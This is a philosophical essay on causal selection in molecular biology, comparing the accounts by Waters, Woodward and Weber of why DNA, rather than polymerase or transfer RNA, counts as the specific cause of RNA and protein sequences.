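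### DNA and polymerase in a bacterium

In molecular biology, the population can be a set of molecules inside one cell. Stegmann illustrates Waters' view with all the RNA molecules in a single bacterium at a given moment. They differ in sequence, and so do the stretches of DNA from which the cell copied them. The RNA polymerase molecules that did the copying all have the same structure, because a bacterium has only one kind.

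If every RNA molecule had been transcribed from the same stretch of DNA, all would have had the same sequence. Swapping the polymerases that made two of them would not have changed their sequences. DNA sequence is therefore the actual difference maker for RNA sequence, while the polymerase is only a potential one.

Waters' encyclopedia entry lists polymerases among the actual difference makers and compares them to on/off switches. This can be reconciled with the previous claim if the two concern different populations. Every RNA molecule was built by a polymerase, so the presence of polymerase does not vary among RNA molecules. It does vary among the genes in a cell, because polymerases are transcribing only some of them. Polymerase can therefore help account for which genes have transcripts, but not for differences in sequence between the transcripts.

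The bacterial case is a good answer to the argument that all causes are on a par simply because they are all causes. DNA and polymerase are both necessary, but only DNA accounts for the differences in sequence. This is a fact about the cell and doesn't depend on why someone asks about sequences. But it is a narrow fact, because, as the current version of *Molecular Genetics* stresses, gene sequences explain only why other chain-like molecules differ in sequence, not how the cell makes those molecules or controls when to make them. Waters himself wrote in later work, quoted in the entry, that such explanations leave a "vast explanatory void".

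### Cells that splice their RNA

Waters and Griffiths disagree about cells that splice and edit their RNA, so the bacterial case does little to settle their dispute. Suppose such a cell makes two different messenger RNAs from copies of one transcript. Both come from the same gene, so DNA cannot account for the difference between them. The splicing agents can, if they differed between the two cases and exchanging them would have exchanged the products. In the population of all messenger RNAs in such a cell, DNA does not meet (a), because the same gene goes with different products, or (c), because changing the splicing agents would change some of the sequences. Weber adds that RNA editing and the enzymes that modify a protein after the ribosome has built it are also sources of actual differences between proteins. DNA is still *an* actual difference maker for these products, but so are these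 other causes, and the definition does not rank them.

To break the tie, Waters adds causal specificity, the degree to which many different settings of a cause lead to many different states of the effect. *Causal selection in context* reports his argument that changes in a DNA sequence would alter the RNA sequence in many different and very specific ways. A polymerase is more like an on/off switch. Waters grants in the encyclopedia that splicing complexes are also specific to some degree, since in some cells they differ in several ways that lead to several different products. He therefore claims a distinctive role for DNA in determining the sequences of unprocessed RNA, and extends the claim to processed RNA and proteins only "with important qualifications".

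A primary transcript has not yet been spliced, so DNA plays much the same causal role there as in a bacterium. For proteins, Waters has to compare how specific DNA and the splicing agents are. A cause either accounts for some of the actual variation or it does not, but specificity comes in degrees, so DNA could be far more specific than the splicing agents for one set of proteins and only slightly more specific for another.

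Critics have objected that DNA is not the only specific actual difference maker for what genes produce. Janella Baxter, a philosopher of biology, replies in *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* that these critics mistake Waters' favourite example for his thesis. His criterion applies to any kind of variable, so splicing agents that meet it do not refute it. Baxter is right about the criterion. But *Causal selection in context* points out that Waters also wanted to explain why so much research centres on DNA, and for that purpose it matters how often DNA is the cause that meets the criterion.

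### When nothing varies

Waters's definition of an actual difference maker applies only where there are actual differences. It does not apply to one strand of DNA and the one RNA molecule that a cell copies from it, because a single molecule cannot differ from itself. It also does not apply to a thousand identical copies. But most biologists would say that the DNA determines the RNA's sequence in these cases.

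Waters accepts the consequence, writing that "the causal distinctiveness of DNA is in the population." Stegmann quotes a passage in which Waters says that biologists who could study only a single instance, or only identical outcomes, would have no basis for saying that DNA rather than polymerase determined the sequence, and that DNA might look like mere scaffolding for building the RNA.

Stegmann replies with a 1961 experiment in which Heinrich Matthaei and Marshall Nirenberg took the protein-making machinery out of cells and added poly-U, an artificial RNA whose only base is U. The mixture produced chains of a single amino acid, phenylalanine, which identified the first "word" of the genetic code. The templates did not differ from one another in sequence, and neither did the products. Matthaei and Nirenberg nevertheless concluded that poly-U appeared to work as a template, or messenger RNA.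 Other laboratories reasoned the same way. When an RNA of alternating U and C yielded a chain of alternating serine and leucine, the experimenters described the RNA as "directing" the synthesis.

A defender of Waters might say that these scientists drew a conclusion their data did not support. Stegmann finds this hard to believe, because drawing such conclusions was general practice. The defence would also be awkward for an account meant to fit how geneticists explain their results.

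Even when the whole set of trials is considered, Waters' definition gives no reason to say that only the template determined the order of the amino acids. Matthaei and Nirenberg also tested other RNAs, including one made only of A and one made only of C, and these yielded no chain. Across those trials, the kind of RNA is the actual difference maker for whether a chain appears. But they also ran trials in which they kept poly-U as the template and varied the amino acids in the tube, and only the tube with phenylalanine yielded a chain. Across these trials, the amino acid is the actual difference maker and the template is not. Stegmann argues that on Waters' account, the experimenters should have discounted these trials when they concluded that the template determines the sequence. In fact, the trials were a crucial part of their evidence. If all the trials are pooled, the template and the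 amino acid both count as actual difference makers for the presence of a chain.

Baxter tries to answer Stegmann by changing the population. Waters allows a population to be in nature or in a laboratory, so the relevant one may be the natural population that the test tubes represent, where genes often do vary. This preserves the verdict that biologists want, but whether the RNA in a tube determined the sequence of a chain would then depend on what other molecules were like in organisms elsewhere. Baxter's answer also needs a rule to decide which population an experiment represents. Without one, a biologist could obtain a different verdict by naming a different population.

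Weber gives the example of reticulocytes, the immature cells in the body that become red blood cells. They make only haemoglobin, so their messenger RNA would not be an actual difference maker. Adult haemoglobin does contain two kinds of chain, which come from different genes, and messenger RNA accounts for the difference between them. But nothing varies if one considers only one kind of chain. Weber thinks Waters could still reply that nobody would give genes a special causal role if all cells were like reticulocytes. Other cells, including those from which reticulocytes develop, make many different proteins, and for Waters this refutes parity. Weber is not fully satisfied, since it seems natural to describe the role of messenger RNA in exactly the same terms in both kinds of cell.

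The scaffold reply is right that someone who had seen only one RNA sequence and one protein sequence could hardly tell whether the order of the bases mattered, and Waters' own wording is largely about what biologists would have a basis for saying. But the order could matter even if no one could tell. The machinery in the poly-U tube worked as it does in a cell, so if one group of three U's had been GUG instead, the chain would have had a valine at that point. On the interventionist theory that Waters adopts, this is a causal fact about the tube, whether or not the population contains any other RNA.

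Waters' account therefore works better for explaining differences than for saying what it means to determine a sequence. Geneticists who ask why one fly has red eyes and another purple need a cause that actually varies. Those who say that a template determines the order of amino acids seem to mean something that would be true of a single molecule, so they have to consider changes that never happened. But considering such changes makes it harder to exclude other causes. If the transfer RNAs that pair with UUU had carried valine, the chain in the tube would have been all valine, even with the same template.

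## Woodward: fine-grained control over an effect

Woodward compares causes by how finely changing them could control an effect. He includes changes that never happen, so his account applies to the tube of poly-U as well as to a cell full of different RNAs. Different base swaps in the poly-U template would have produced a great many different amino acid sequences, whereas removing the ribosomes would only have stopped production.

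### From influence to INF

Woodward, like Waters before him, adapted the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 2000 that causation is a matter of influence. An event C influences an event E if C could have happened in a substantial range of slightly different ways, and at least some of these would have changed how E happened. Woodward (2006) illustrates this in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* with Suzy, who throws a rock at a bottle. If she had thrown it a little earlier, the bottle would have shattered a little earlier, and a different throw would have scattered the glass differently.

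Lewis wanted to tell causes from non-causes, and he used influence to rule out the throw of Billy, whose rock would have broken the bottle a moment after Suzy's. Small changes in Suzy's throw affect when and how the bottle breaks, but small changes in Billy's do not. Weber points out that this contrast holds only for small changes. If Billy had thrown much earlier, his rock would have arrived first.

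Ferreira Ruiz (2021) says in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* that there is broad agreement that influence fails as a definition of causation. Goh (2020), for instance, argues that it doesn't capture our sense that one of two shots at a jar may be more of a cause of the shattering than the other. This does little harm to Woodward's account in *Causation in Biology* (2009, in print 2010), because he uses the intervention test to separate causes from non-causes, and influence only to distinguish among causes.

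Woodward also replaces Lewis's events with variables and drops the restriction to small changes. Replacing a whole gene sequence therefore counts as much as replacing one base. Weber suspects this gives up one of the main strengths of Lewis's notion, though he admits it is hard to say what makes one intervention larger than another.

Woodward calls the resulting condition INF. Put plainly, a cause has fine-grained influence over an effect if it has many settings, most settings lead to an outcome of their own, and between them the settings reach most of the possible outcomes. More exactly, let F be the mapping from states of the cause C to states of the effect E. INF then requires the following:

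- C and E each have a number of different possible states.
- F is a function or close to one, so the same state of C does not go with different states of E on different occasions.
- Not too many states of C lead to the same state of E.
- Most states of E result from some state of C.
- F describes what would happen under interventions on C, and not just a correlation.
- When and where E occurs depends on when and where C occurs.

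A function is one-to-one (injective) if no two settings give the same outcome, and onto (surjective) if every outcome results from some setting. A function that is both is bijective, which is Woodward's ideal case. A radio dial with four positions illustrates these possibilities.

| Dial position | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Not a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | news | news | news on some days, jazz on others |
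| 2 | jazz | news | jazz |
| 3 | sport | jazz | sport |
| 4 | drama | jazz | drama |

If news, jazz, sport and drama are the only stations, the one-to-one dial is bijective. With two more stations that no position could reach, it would still be one-to-one but no longer onto. The many-to-one dial gives less control, since turning it from 1 to 2 changes nothing. On the last dial, setting the position to 1 does not determine which station plays.

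### The dial and the switch

Woodward illustrates fine-grained control with a radio. The on/off switch determines whether a listener hears anything, but has almost no influence over which station they hear. The dial has many positions that correspond to many stations. He thinks DNA sequence is like the dial, because many variations in it correspond to different sequences of RNA and protein, whereas RNA polymerase is like the switch.

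"Many", "most" and "not too many" are vague, and Weber says Woodward meant them to be. INF is therefore a matter of degree. According to Weber, one relation can satisfy it better than another by linking more states or by having a mapping closer to a bijection. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues later proposed a single measure in bits in *Measuring causal specificity* (2015).

Ferreira Ruiz argues that these two ways are independent and can conflict. An on/off switch has only two positions, the fewest states a variable can have, but each position gives a different outcome, so the mapping is perfectly one-to-one. Everyone in the debate treats the switch as the standard example of a non-specific cause, yet it would be maximally specific if judged by its mapping alone.

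The objection shows that INF alone does not rank every pair of causes, but it does less to undermine the comparison Woodward cares about. DNA sequence has vastly more states than the polymerase, and both map one-to-one to RNA, so DNA ranks as the more specific cause. Messenger RNA is harder to compare with a switch, because several messenger RNAs can yield the same protein. Anyone who still considers messenger RNA more specific must be giving more weight to the number of states than to whether the mapping is one-to-one.

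### One cause, one effect

Woodward distinguishes INF from another idea also called specificity, the ideal that one type of cause produces only one type of effect and is the only type of cause that produces it. In Ferreira Ruiz's example, smoking causes heart disease as well as lung cancer, and asbestos exposure also causes lung cancer, so the link between smoking and lung cancer meets neither condition.

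This ideal concerns how many other causes and effects there are, while INF concerns how the states of one cause correspond to the states of one effect. A switch that controls a single lamp, which nothing else can turn on, fits the ideal but gives only coarse control. The fly gene *purple* fits the ideal poorly because it has several visible effects, but changes in its sequence could still have fine-grained influence over the RNA that the cell copies from it. Evidence that genes have many effects therefore does not count against the claim that DNA is specific in the sense of INF.

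### Stability and proportionality

Specificity is one of three properties that Woodward uses to compare causal relationships in biology. Another is stability, or invariance under changes in background conditions. In his 2006 paper, he calls a relationship "sensitive" if such changes easily disrupt it. Suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he keeps his promise, and the bottle breaks. The breaking depends on the scratch, but the scratch would not have led to it if Billy had been away or had made no promise. The relationship between a rock hitting a bottle and the bottle breaking is more stable, because it holds in many places, at many times and in most weather.

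Woodward finds that people are uneasy about the claim that Suzy's scratch caused the breaking. Some may deny that the scratch was a cause at all, and others may accept the claim as true but misleading or a poor explanation. He thinks this unease has more to do with whether, in other circumstances, the effect would still follow the cause than with whether it would still be absent without the cause. The claim becomes easier to accept when someone spells out the intermediate steps, each of which is more stable than the whole chain. One can also ask whether a gene variant would still produce a trait in other organisms of the species or in other environments.

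Proportionality concerns whether a description of the cause contains the right amount of detail for the effect. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward discusses Sophie, a pigeon who pecks only at red targets. If she pecks at a scarlet target, it is better to say that she pecked because it was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at a crimson one too. Similarly, to explain why a haemoglobin chain has glutamic acid at a particular position, it is enough to say that the codon is one of those for glutamic acid. Specifying that it was GAG rather than GAA adds unnecessary detail, since either codon would have produced the same amino acid.

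A cause can score high on one of these properties and low on another. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, shows this by listing every combination of switch and dial for a radio with eight stations. Each dial position brings in a different station when the radio is on, but all eight give silence when it is off, so the dial is then not a cause of anything one hears. The switch makes a difference at every dial position. The dial is therefore more specific than the switch, but its influence is less stable across settings of the other control. The switch is also perfectly proportional to whether there is any sound, although it is as coarse as a cause can be.

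Genes and polymerase are related in much the same way. A change in a gene's sequence makes no difference to a cell's RNA if no polymerase is transcribing that gene. So Woodward's three properties do not all favour DNA, and anyone who argues that genes are special because they are specific has to explain why specificity should count for more than stability here.

### From DNA to protein, step by step

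Weber applies INF to each stage at which one sequence gives rise to another. He treats the sequences as variables with finitely many values and considers how the values of the first map onto those of the second.

| Step | Mapping | Satisfies INF? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA → DNA (replication) | one-to-one and onto | yes |
| DNA → RNA in bacteria | one-to-one and onto | yes |
| RNA → DNA (reverse transcription) | one-to-one and onto | yes |
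| DNA → primary transcript in animals, plants and fungi | one-to-one and onto | yes |
| Primary transcript → messenger RNA in the same organisms | not a function | no |
| Exons of the primary transcript → protein domains | many-to-one and onto | yes |
| Messenger RNA → protein | many-to-one and onto | yes |

The first four steps are one-to-one because each base pairs with a particular partner. Reverse transcription, in which an enzyme builds DNA from an RNA template, is as specific as ordinary transcription, so INF gives DNA no advantage over RNA.

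The last two rows apply to proteins before other enzymes modify them. Exons are the stretches of a transcript that splicing can keep, and protein domains are the parts of a protein that often correspond to them. Both mappings are many-to-one because the genetic code is redundant, with 61 of its 64 codons corresponding to only 20 amino acids. For a chain of 100 amino acids, there are about 10^130 possible orders of amino acids and about 10^178 stretches of messenger RNA that could yield one of them, so on average about 10^48 stretches yield the same chain. Since that number is small only as a proportion of the total, messenger RNA satisfies INF's "not too many" clause only if the clause is about proportions.

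The exception is the step from primary transcript to messenger RNA. Because of alternative splicing and RNA editing, the same transcript can correspond to several messenger RNAs. Weber adds, crediting Stegmann, that this step may not be causal at all, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect and the stretches that splicing keeps are the same pieces of molecule before and after.

Whether a step counts as a function also depends on what one holds fixed. If the splicing and editing agents stayed the same, a given transcript would presumably yield the same messenger RNA each time. If the transfer RNAs changed, a given messenger RNA could yield different proteins, and the last step would not be a function either. Weber can treat the two steps differently because splicing agents vary from cell to cell, while transfer RNAs hardly vary. The table therefore partly reflects how stable each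 step is under the variation found in actual cells. The choice of background thus brings back some of the actual variation that INF was supposed to keep out of the comparison of causes.

Alternative splicing may produce several hundred proteins from one gene, but Weber considers this a small number compared with how many could be produced by changing the gene's sequence.

### The Central Dogma

Biologists had a causal idea of this kind long before philosophers defined INF. In 1957 the molecular biologist Francis Crick tried to explain how a cell with a limited set of enzymes could make thousands of different proteins. The cell could not need a special enzyme for each protein, because that enzyme is itself a protein and would need another, and so on without end. Crick proposed what he called the Sequence Hypothesis, that the sequence of bases in a nucleic acid (DNA or RNA) codes for the sequence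 of amino acids in a protein. He added in his Central Dogma that once information has passed into protein, it cannot get out again. He used "information" to mean "the precise determination of sequence".

Weber (2006), in *The Central Dogma as a Thesis of Causal Specificity*, argues that both hypotheses are causal claims and that talk of information is dispensable. He relies on the evidence that Crick found most telling, Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat's work on the tobacco mosaic virus, which consists of RNA in a protein coat. Fraenkel-Conrat combined RNA from a strain called HR with coat protein from another strain. Antibodies against HR protein did not neutralise these hybrids, but plants infected with them showed HR symptoms, and the new virus particles had HR coats. The RNA had therefore made a difference to the protein of the next generation, while the original coat protein had not affected the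 RNA.

Weber interprets Crick as saying that nucleic acid is the actual difference maker for a cell's proteins, and that protein is not the actual difference maker for other proteins or for nucleic acids. This does not hold for cells that splice and edit their RNA. For those cells Weber, like Waters, turns to specificity, and calls nucleic acids by far the most specific of several difference makers. In his later paper he adds that the link between exons and protein domains preserves a version of the Central Dogma despite what biologists have since discovered about RNA processing.

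Fraenkel-Conrat's experiment is good evidence for the direction of causation but provides little evidence about specificity. As Weber sets it out, the RNA and protein variables each have two values, HR or not, so the relation is formally no finer than an on/off switch. That result did not justify Crick's word "precise". Crick also cited Vernon Ingram's discovery of the single changed amino acid in sickle cell haemoglobin, which bears more directly on precision. But Ingram could not intervene on the gene, as Weber notes, so his evidence was weaker in that respect.

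### Parity and the value of specificity

According to Calcott, Woodward suggests that specificity could provide the principled distinction that the parity thesis rules out. Woodward does not conclude that DNA is the only specific cause, that specific causes are always more important to study, or that genes have stable effects on whole traits. INF alone could not show that DNA is the only specific cause, since Weber argues that transfer RNAs satisfy it about as well as messenger RNA does. Weber later limits the changes that count for this reason.

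Weber proposed in 2006 that a scale of specificity could replace the choice between parity and a sharp division. RNA polymerases come near the bottom, because an animal cell typically has only three kinds, and any of them either transcribes a given gene or does not. Splicing agents rank higher, chemical tags on DNA and its packaging proteins perhaps higher still, and nucleic acid sequence far above them all. The order depends on the effect, which in this ranking is which proteins a cell contains. In his later paper, which concerns the sequence of a protein, Weber notes that as far as he knows the chemical tags affect only how much of a product the cell makes.

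In the 2006 paper, Weber also excludes environmental factors from the scale, because they usually vary continuously and he defines specificity for discrete variables. This would be a poor reason to rank genes above temperature or nutrition, since it depends on his definition rather than on what those factors do. Woodward's condition has no such restriction, and Weber later reports that Woodward allows continuous variables. Biologists then have to find out case by case whether the environment has fine-grained influence over development.

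Such a scale may not trouble developmental systems theorists much. Calcott observes that Oyama's parity of reasoning allows criteria like INF, provided they are applied consistently. Ferreira Ruiz expects defenders of parity to stress that many factors share the property, and their opponents to stress how much more of it DNA has. On the evidence so far, the theorists can still claim that development does not involve two fundamental kinds of resource, but they cannot also claim that DNA and RNA polymerase are causally alike with respect to a protein's sequence. A difference this large is an objective fact about the two molecules, even if it is a difference of degree.

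Woodward argues that biologists should prefer to cite specific causes because they give finer control over an effect. Someone who can set a specific cause can choose among many outcomes, while a switch offers only two. Specific causes are also useful for explanation, which on his theory consists in showing what would have happened if things had been different. From the DNA sequence, we can learn which RNA a cell would have made for each of a vast number of changes, while from the polymerase we mostly learn whether it would have made any. According to *Causal selection in context*, such properties are attractive grounds for selecting causes because they are general dimensions on which any causal relationship can vary.

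A 2023 draft of *Causal selection in context* argues that philosophers came to regard specificity as so important partly because they look for features that successful scientific explanations share, and genetics has been very successful. If that were the only reason to value specificity, using it to justify the attention that genes receive would be circular in the way Oyama describes. The argument from control avoids this circularity because it also applies outside genetics, for example to radios.

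Embryology offers some independent support. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells in salamanders and produced an embryo with two heads. Biologists at first supposed that the cluster instructed the surrounding cells, but later experiments showed that those cells already had the capacity to form the extra structures and that the cluster only triggered their formation. Embryologists call such a trigger a permissive cause, as opposed to an instructive one. Woodward suggests that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones. Calcott thinks this comparison misses how one cause can change what another does, as the radio's switch changes what its dial does. But embryologists drew this distinction between groups of cells, so a concern with something like specificity is not peculiar to the study of genes.

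## Weber: only biologically normal changes count

Woodward's condition INF does not distinguish DNA from transfer RNA, because it also counts changes that never happen. Weber calls this a real challenge for opponents of parity and responds by limiting which changes count.

### The transfer RNA problem

Suppose an intervention leaves a cell's messenger RNA alone but makes the transfer RNA for GAG carry valine instead of glutamic acid. The ribosome would then add valine wherever the message has GAG. There are 20^61 (about 10^79) ways to assign one of 20 amino acids to each of the 61 codons, and a long message would yield different proteins under a great many of them.

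This does not yet give every possible protein, because under any one assignment every GAG in a message is translated into the same amino acid. Poly-U, whose only codon is UUU, could yield just 20 different chains. Weber therefore adopts Stegmann's suggestion of letting the transfer RNAs change while the ribosome is working. If an intervention replaced them after each step, even poly-U could yield any sequence of amino acids. The messenger RNA would still fix the length of the chain, though Weber suspects that one could get around this limit too. The same argument works for the synthetases, the enzymes that load the transfer RNAs. Probably no laboratory could make such a series of changes, but they are physically possible, which is all the interventionist account requires.

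For a chain of a given length, then, transfer RNA can produce as many different proteins as messenger RNA can. If a setting of transfer RNA is the list of amino acids delivered at each step, the mapping to proteins is one-to-one, which is closer to Woodward's ideal than the many-to-one mapping from messenger RNA. Yet biologists say that messenger RNA determines a protein's sequence and treat transfer RNA as part of the machinery, a distinction that INF alone does not justify.

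### Two repairs that Weber rejects

One could combine INF with Waters' idea and look for the most specific actual difference maker. This excludes transfer RNA, because nearly all organisms use the same genetic code. Known exceptions include mitochondria (which supply cells with energy) and trypanosomes (the parasites that cause sleeping sickness). Weber objects that this approach brings back the weaknesses of Waters' account. It cannot identify an actual difference maker where nothing varies, as in reticulocytes, and elsewhere the result depends on which population one chooses.

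Perhaps the difference is the size of the change required. One can get any protein by altering a single messenger RNA molecule once, whereas doing so through transfer RNA requires replacing many molecules, possibly after every step. Lewis's original notion of influence, which covered only small alterations, seems to capture this difference.

Weber asks why the size of an intervention should matter. It matters in Lewis's rock-throwing case, but nothing in the cell corresponds to Billy's redundant throw, since messenger RNA and transfer RNA are both necessary. It is also unclear how to measure that size, or even how to count interventions.

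Weber looks for an answer in the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall's account of explanation but doesn't find one. On her view, the best causes to cite take little detail to describe and make an effect much more robust, so that it would have happened even if the past had been quite different. But a particular messenger RNA and a particular set of transfer RNAs make the synthesis of a given protein about equally robust, and Weber sees no reason why one should take more detail to describe than the other.

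### Relevant and irrelevant counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, imagine a student who got an F on a test. She would not have got it if a lion had eaten the teacher, if gravity had suddenly weakened or if she had drunk less the night before. All three counterfactuals may be true, but only the last is worth considering, because it points to something she could do differently.

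Hitchcock and Knobe think that people rank events from normal to abnormal, and select causes by asking how things would have gone if something more normal had happened in place of an abnormal event. Normality here combines what usually happens with what ought to happen, including how artifacts and organisms should work. In the case of the missing pens, where only the professor broke a rule, participants rated their agreement that the professor caused the problem at 5.2 on a seven-point scale, and their agreement that the staff member caused it at 2.8. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that selecting causes this way is useful because it tends to pick out good places to intervene.

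Weber proposes that biologists also ignore some true counterfactuals, though not because of rules of conduct. He says his notion of normality is neither value-laden nor statistical, so the analogy with the pen case is looser than it looks. The relevant question in the pen case replaces an abnormal event with a normal one. Asking what a healthy cell would have made if its haemoglobin gene had mutated does the reverse. Weber takes from the pen case only the general point that a counterfactual can be true and still irrelevant, so he needs his own reason for excluding the counterfactuals he does.

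### The two conditions

A biologically normal intervention is an intervention in Woodward's sense that meets two further conditions:

- Natural processes could also bring the change about. Weber's examples are spontaneous mutation, errors in copying DNA, and transposition, in which a stretch of DNA moves to another place in the genome.
- The change is compatible with the continued existence of the organism or cell under study.

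A change made in a laboratory can count as biologically normal if a natural process could have produced the same change, which Weber says is often true of genetic engineering. Weber's two conditions are stricter in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*. Natural processes must have a non-negligible probability of producing the change, and the rest of the organism must continue to function normally.

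It takes both conditions to exclude the transfer RNA scenarios. If all of a cell's transfer RNAs carried new amino acids, most of its proteins would come out wrong and the cell would die. The cell would survive if the change affected only the few transfer RNAs about to add amino acids to one particular protein chain, and these were removed straight afterwards. But Weber sees no way for such a change to occur in the normal course of a cell's life.

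### Selecting a cause in three steps

On Weber's account, biologists select causes as follows:

1. List all the causally relevant factors.
2. Keep those that biologically normal interventions can change.
3. Of these, pick the ones with the highest degree of INF.

The table applies the procedure to the sequence of a protein.

| Cause | Can it change normally? | How specific is it over those changes? | Outcome |
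|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and messenger RNA | yes, for example by mutation | very highly | selected |
| Splicing agents | yes, they differ between cells | moderately | dropped at step 3 |
| RNA polymerase | yes, different types can be active | hardly at all, since the type affects only the rate of production | dropped at step 3 |
| Transfer RNAs and synthetases | not in the ways that would make them highly specific | does not arise | dropped at step 2 |

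As with transfer RNA, Weber doesn't count every change to splicing that is possible in principle. He excludes changing what the splicing enzymes recognise from one cut to the next, which could produce a vast number of proteins from one transcript.

The second step works better if it limits the range of changes for each cause instead of removing whole causes from the list. Some changes to the genetic code occur in nature, and organisms survive them. In certain mitochondria and microbes, a stop codon, which normally ends the chain, corresponds to an amino acid instead. Baxter notes in *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* that a 2014 survey of wild microbes found this to be much more common than biologists had thought. Read strictly, step two would therefore have to keep transfer RNA on the list. Transfer RNA would still lose at step three if only modest changes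 of this kind counted. Weber seems to allow step two to limit changes rather than remove causes, because he dismisses only the counterfactuals that would make transfer RNA highly specific.

Since the changes only have to be possible, the procedure gives the same answer for a reticulocyte as for a cell that makes thousands of proteins. This is its main advantage over Waters' account. The procedure is harder to apply to the tube of poly-U, because Matthaei and Nirenberg's mixture was not alive. New transfer RNAs could not have killed it, so it is unclear how the survival condition applies. Weber could reply that the tube represents a living cell, but this has the same gap as Baxter's defence of Waters.

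Weber justifies his restriction by appealing to what biologists want to explain. Large parts of biology, he says, are about how organisms stay alive, grow and reproduce. Biologically normal changes occur in living things, and life depends on them to maintain itself and evolve. Biologists can't learn how organisms do these things from what would happen in "highly contrived possible worlds".

### Lethal mutations

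Taken literally, the second condition excludes lethal mutations, although a biologist would cite the gene just as confidently when the altered protein is fatal. Weber therefore makes an exception for these mutations and asks us to imagine that something else supplies the function the mutation destroyed, or neutralises a harmful new function.

If we can imagine a cell that survives a lethal mutation, though, we could also imagine one that survives a new genetic code. Weber answers that the lethal mutation is much closer to normal functioning, because changing the code after every step would disable the cell's machinery for making proteins. He is right, but his answer makes normality a matter of degree, while his two conditions make it all or nothing. He also compares the mutation only with the most extreme change to transfer RNA. A lasting reassignment of a single codon is more comparable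 to the mutation, and to exclude it Weber has to rely on how many other proteins it would damage.

### Does "normal" already favour genes?

Weber ends his list of natural processes with an "etc." that covers "all known natural causes of genetic variation". He applies his condition more broadly than this wording suggests, because he still counts splicing agents, which a cell can vary without any mutation. If the condition covered only causes of genetic variation, it would define normal changes as the ways in which genes change, and genes would unsurprisingly rank highest. Oyama's parity of reasoning is designed to expose this kind of circularity. A fair version of the condition covers every natural process, and whether transfer RNA meets it then depends on what happens in cells.

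Weber's own defence appeals to function. He argues that part of the function of transfer RNAs and synthetases is to keep the match between codons and amino acids constant, whereas genes and messenger RNAs do not have the function of keeping their sequences the same. It is normal for those sequences to vary, both within one genome and across a population, and life as we know it would be impossible if they didn't. Weber thinks this contrast holds on all the main theories of biological function, whether they define functions as evolutionary adaptations, as dispositions that help an organism survive or as contributions to what a larger system can do. He does not need to decide whether Richard Dawkins is right to deny that genes have functions at all.

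The claim about transfer RNA has good support that doesn't assume genes are special. In 1968 Crick proposed that the code is a frozen accident. Codons could have been paired with other amino acids, but by now any change would alter so many proteins at once that it would be lethal, or at least a severe disadvantage. The claim about genes is less secure, because cells also do a good deal to keep their gene sequences constant, such as using enzymes to correct errors in newly copied DNA. A firmer contrast is that one gene can change while most of the cell's other proteins stay the same, whereas a change in the code affects every protein whose message uses the codon.

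### Engineered transfer RNA

In 2000 Peter Schultz's laboratory reported a transfer RNA that pairs with a stop codon and carries an artificial amino acid, one outside the standard 20. Researchers have since used such molecules in living bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells. They insert a stop codon at a chosen place in a gene, and the transfer RNA adds the artificial amino acid at the corresponding place in the protein. They use this to study how natural proteins change shape and to make antibodies that carry cancer drugs.

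In *Engineering Novel Proteins with Orthogonal tRNA*, Baxter points out that this technology meets Weber's second condition, because the cells survive, but fails his first, because only a laboratory can produce it. Biologists are still interested in it. In her later paper, Baxter concludes that biologists value fine-grained influence on life processes however it comes about, and that the kinds of influence that matter differ between research programmes.

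This is a good objection to Weber's more sweeping remarks about what biologists care about. It weakens his claim about explaining how organisms live less, because he grants that some biological knowledge is about making things. It also doesn't establish parity between transfer RNA and DNA. In Schultz's technique, the gene's sequence determines where the artificial amino acid goes, and the transfer RNA determines only which amino acid it is.

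### Explanations that depend on function

Weber accepts that on his account some causal explanations in biology are "infected by teleology", meaning they depend on what things are for. Philosophers have widely assumed that they could describe causal explanation in biology without mentioning functions, partly because many of them hope to explain functions in causal terms. If Weber is right, we need to know which changes would leave the cell working before we can say why DNA explains a protein's sequence better than transfer RNA does.

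This somewhat weakens his answer to the parity thesis. It is an objective fact that a cell would not survive a scrambled code, but biologists exclude such changes because they want to explain life, and someone with another aim might exclude different changes. *Causal selection in context* adds that the aims that guide which causes scientists select depend partly on the causes that earlier research was equipped to find.

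### Biological possibility

In *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes* (2018), Weber now calls normality a difficult concept and tries to replace it with biological possibility, which comes in degrees and is always relative to an existing organism.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined a "Library of Mendel" containing every genome one could spell with the four DNA bases. An organism is biologically possible, relative to a given genome, if its genome is accessible from that one. Maximilian Huber made this more precise in a 2017 thesis by using edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another. Changing GGCTTC to AACTTC takes two replacements and changing it to AATTTC takes three, so AACTTC is more possible relative to GGCTTC.

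Weber then compares causes at the same level of possibility. Two mutations in the gene for a protein of 300 amino acids could, by his count, produce millions of variants. Changes to transfer RNA could produce the same variants, but each variant would take at least four interventions instead of two, because someone would have to restore the normal transfer RNAs after each altered step. They would also have to replace all the transfer RNAs in the cell or catch the individual molecules about to deliver an amino acid. Weber concludes that, at some level of possibility, DNA and messenger RNA are the most specific causes of a protein's sequence, and that transfer RNA matches their specificity only through less possible changes.

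Several of the earlier difficulties disappear. A lethal mutation needs no exemption, because it can be as few edits away as a harmless one. The comparison does not refer to what transfer RNA is for. There is also a definite limit on how far a gene may change, whereas the first account referred only to what natural processes could do. Baxter thinks that referring to natural processes means little without a number of mutations and a timescale. She adds that a limit of two is too strict for much laboratory work, since the artificial genes for fluorescent proteins used as markers often differ from natural ones by more than two amino acids.

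In his new account, Weber also considers the size of the change, which he had earlier set aside because he saw no reason why it should matter. He now includes it because new genomes arise from existing ones through mutation and recombination. That is a good reason to count edits to DNA, but it doesn't explain how to count changes to a set of transfer RNA molecules. Huber's formal theory does not cover such changes, and Weber assumes that someone could extend it. He also allows a change to be measured by the energy it takes, its effect on fitness or whether cells have a mechanism for it, and the choice among these measures could decide the comparison in advance.

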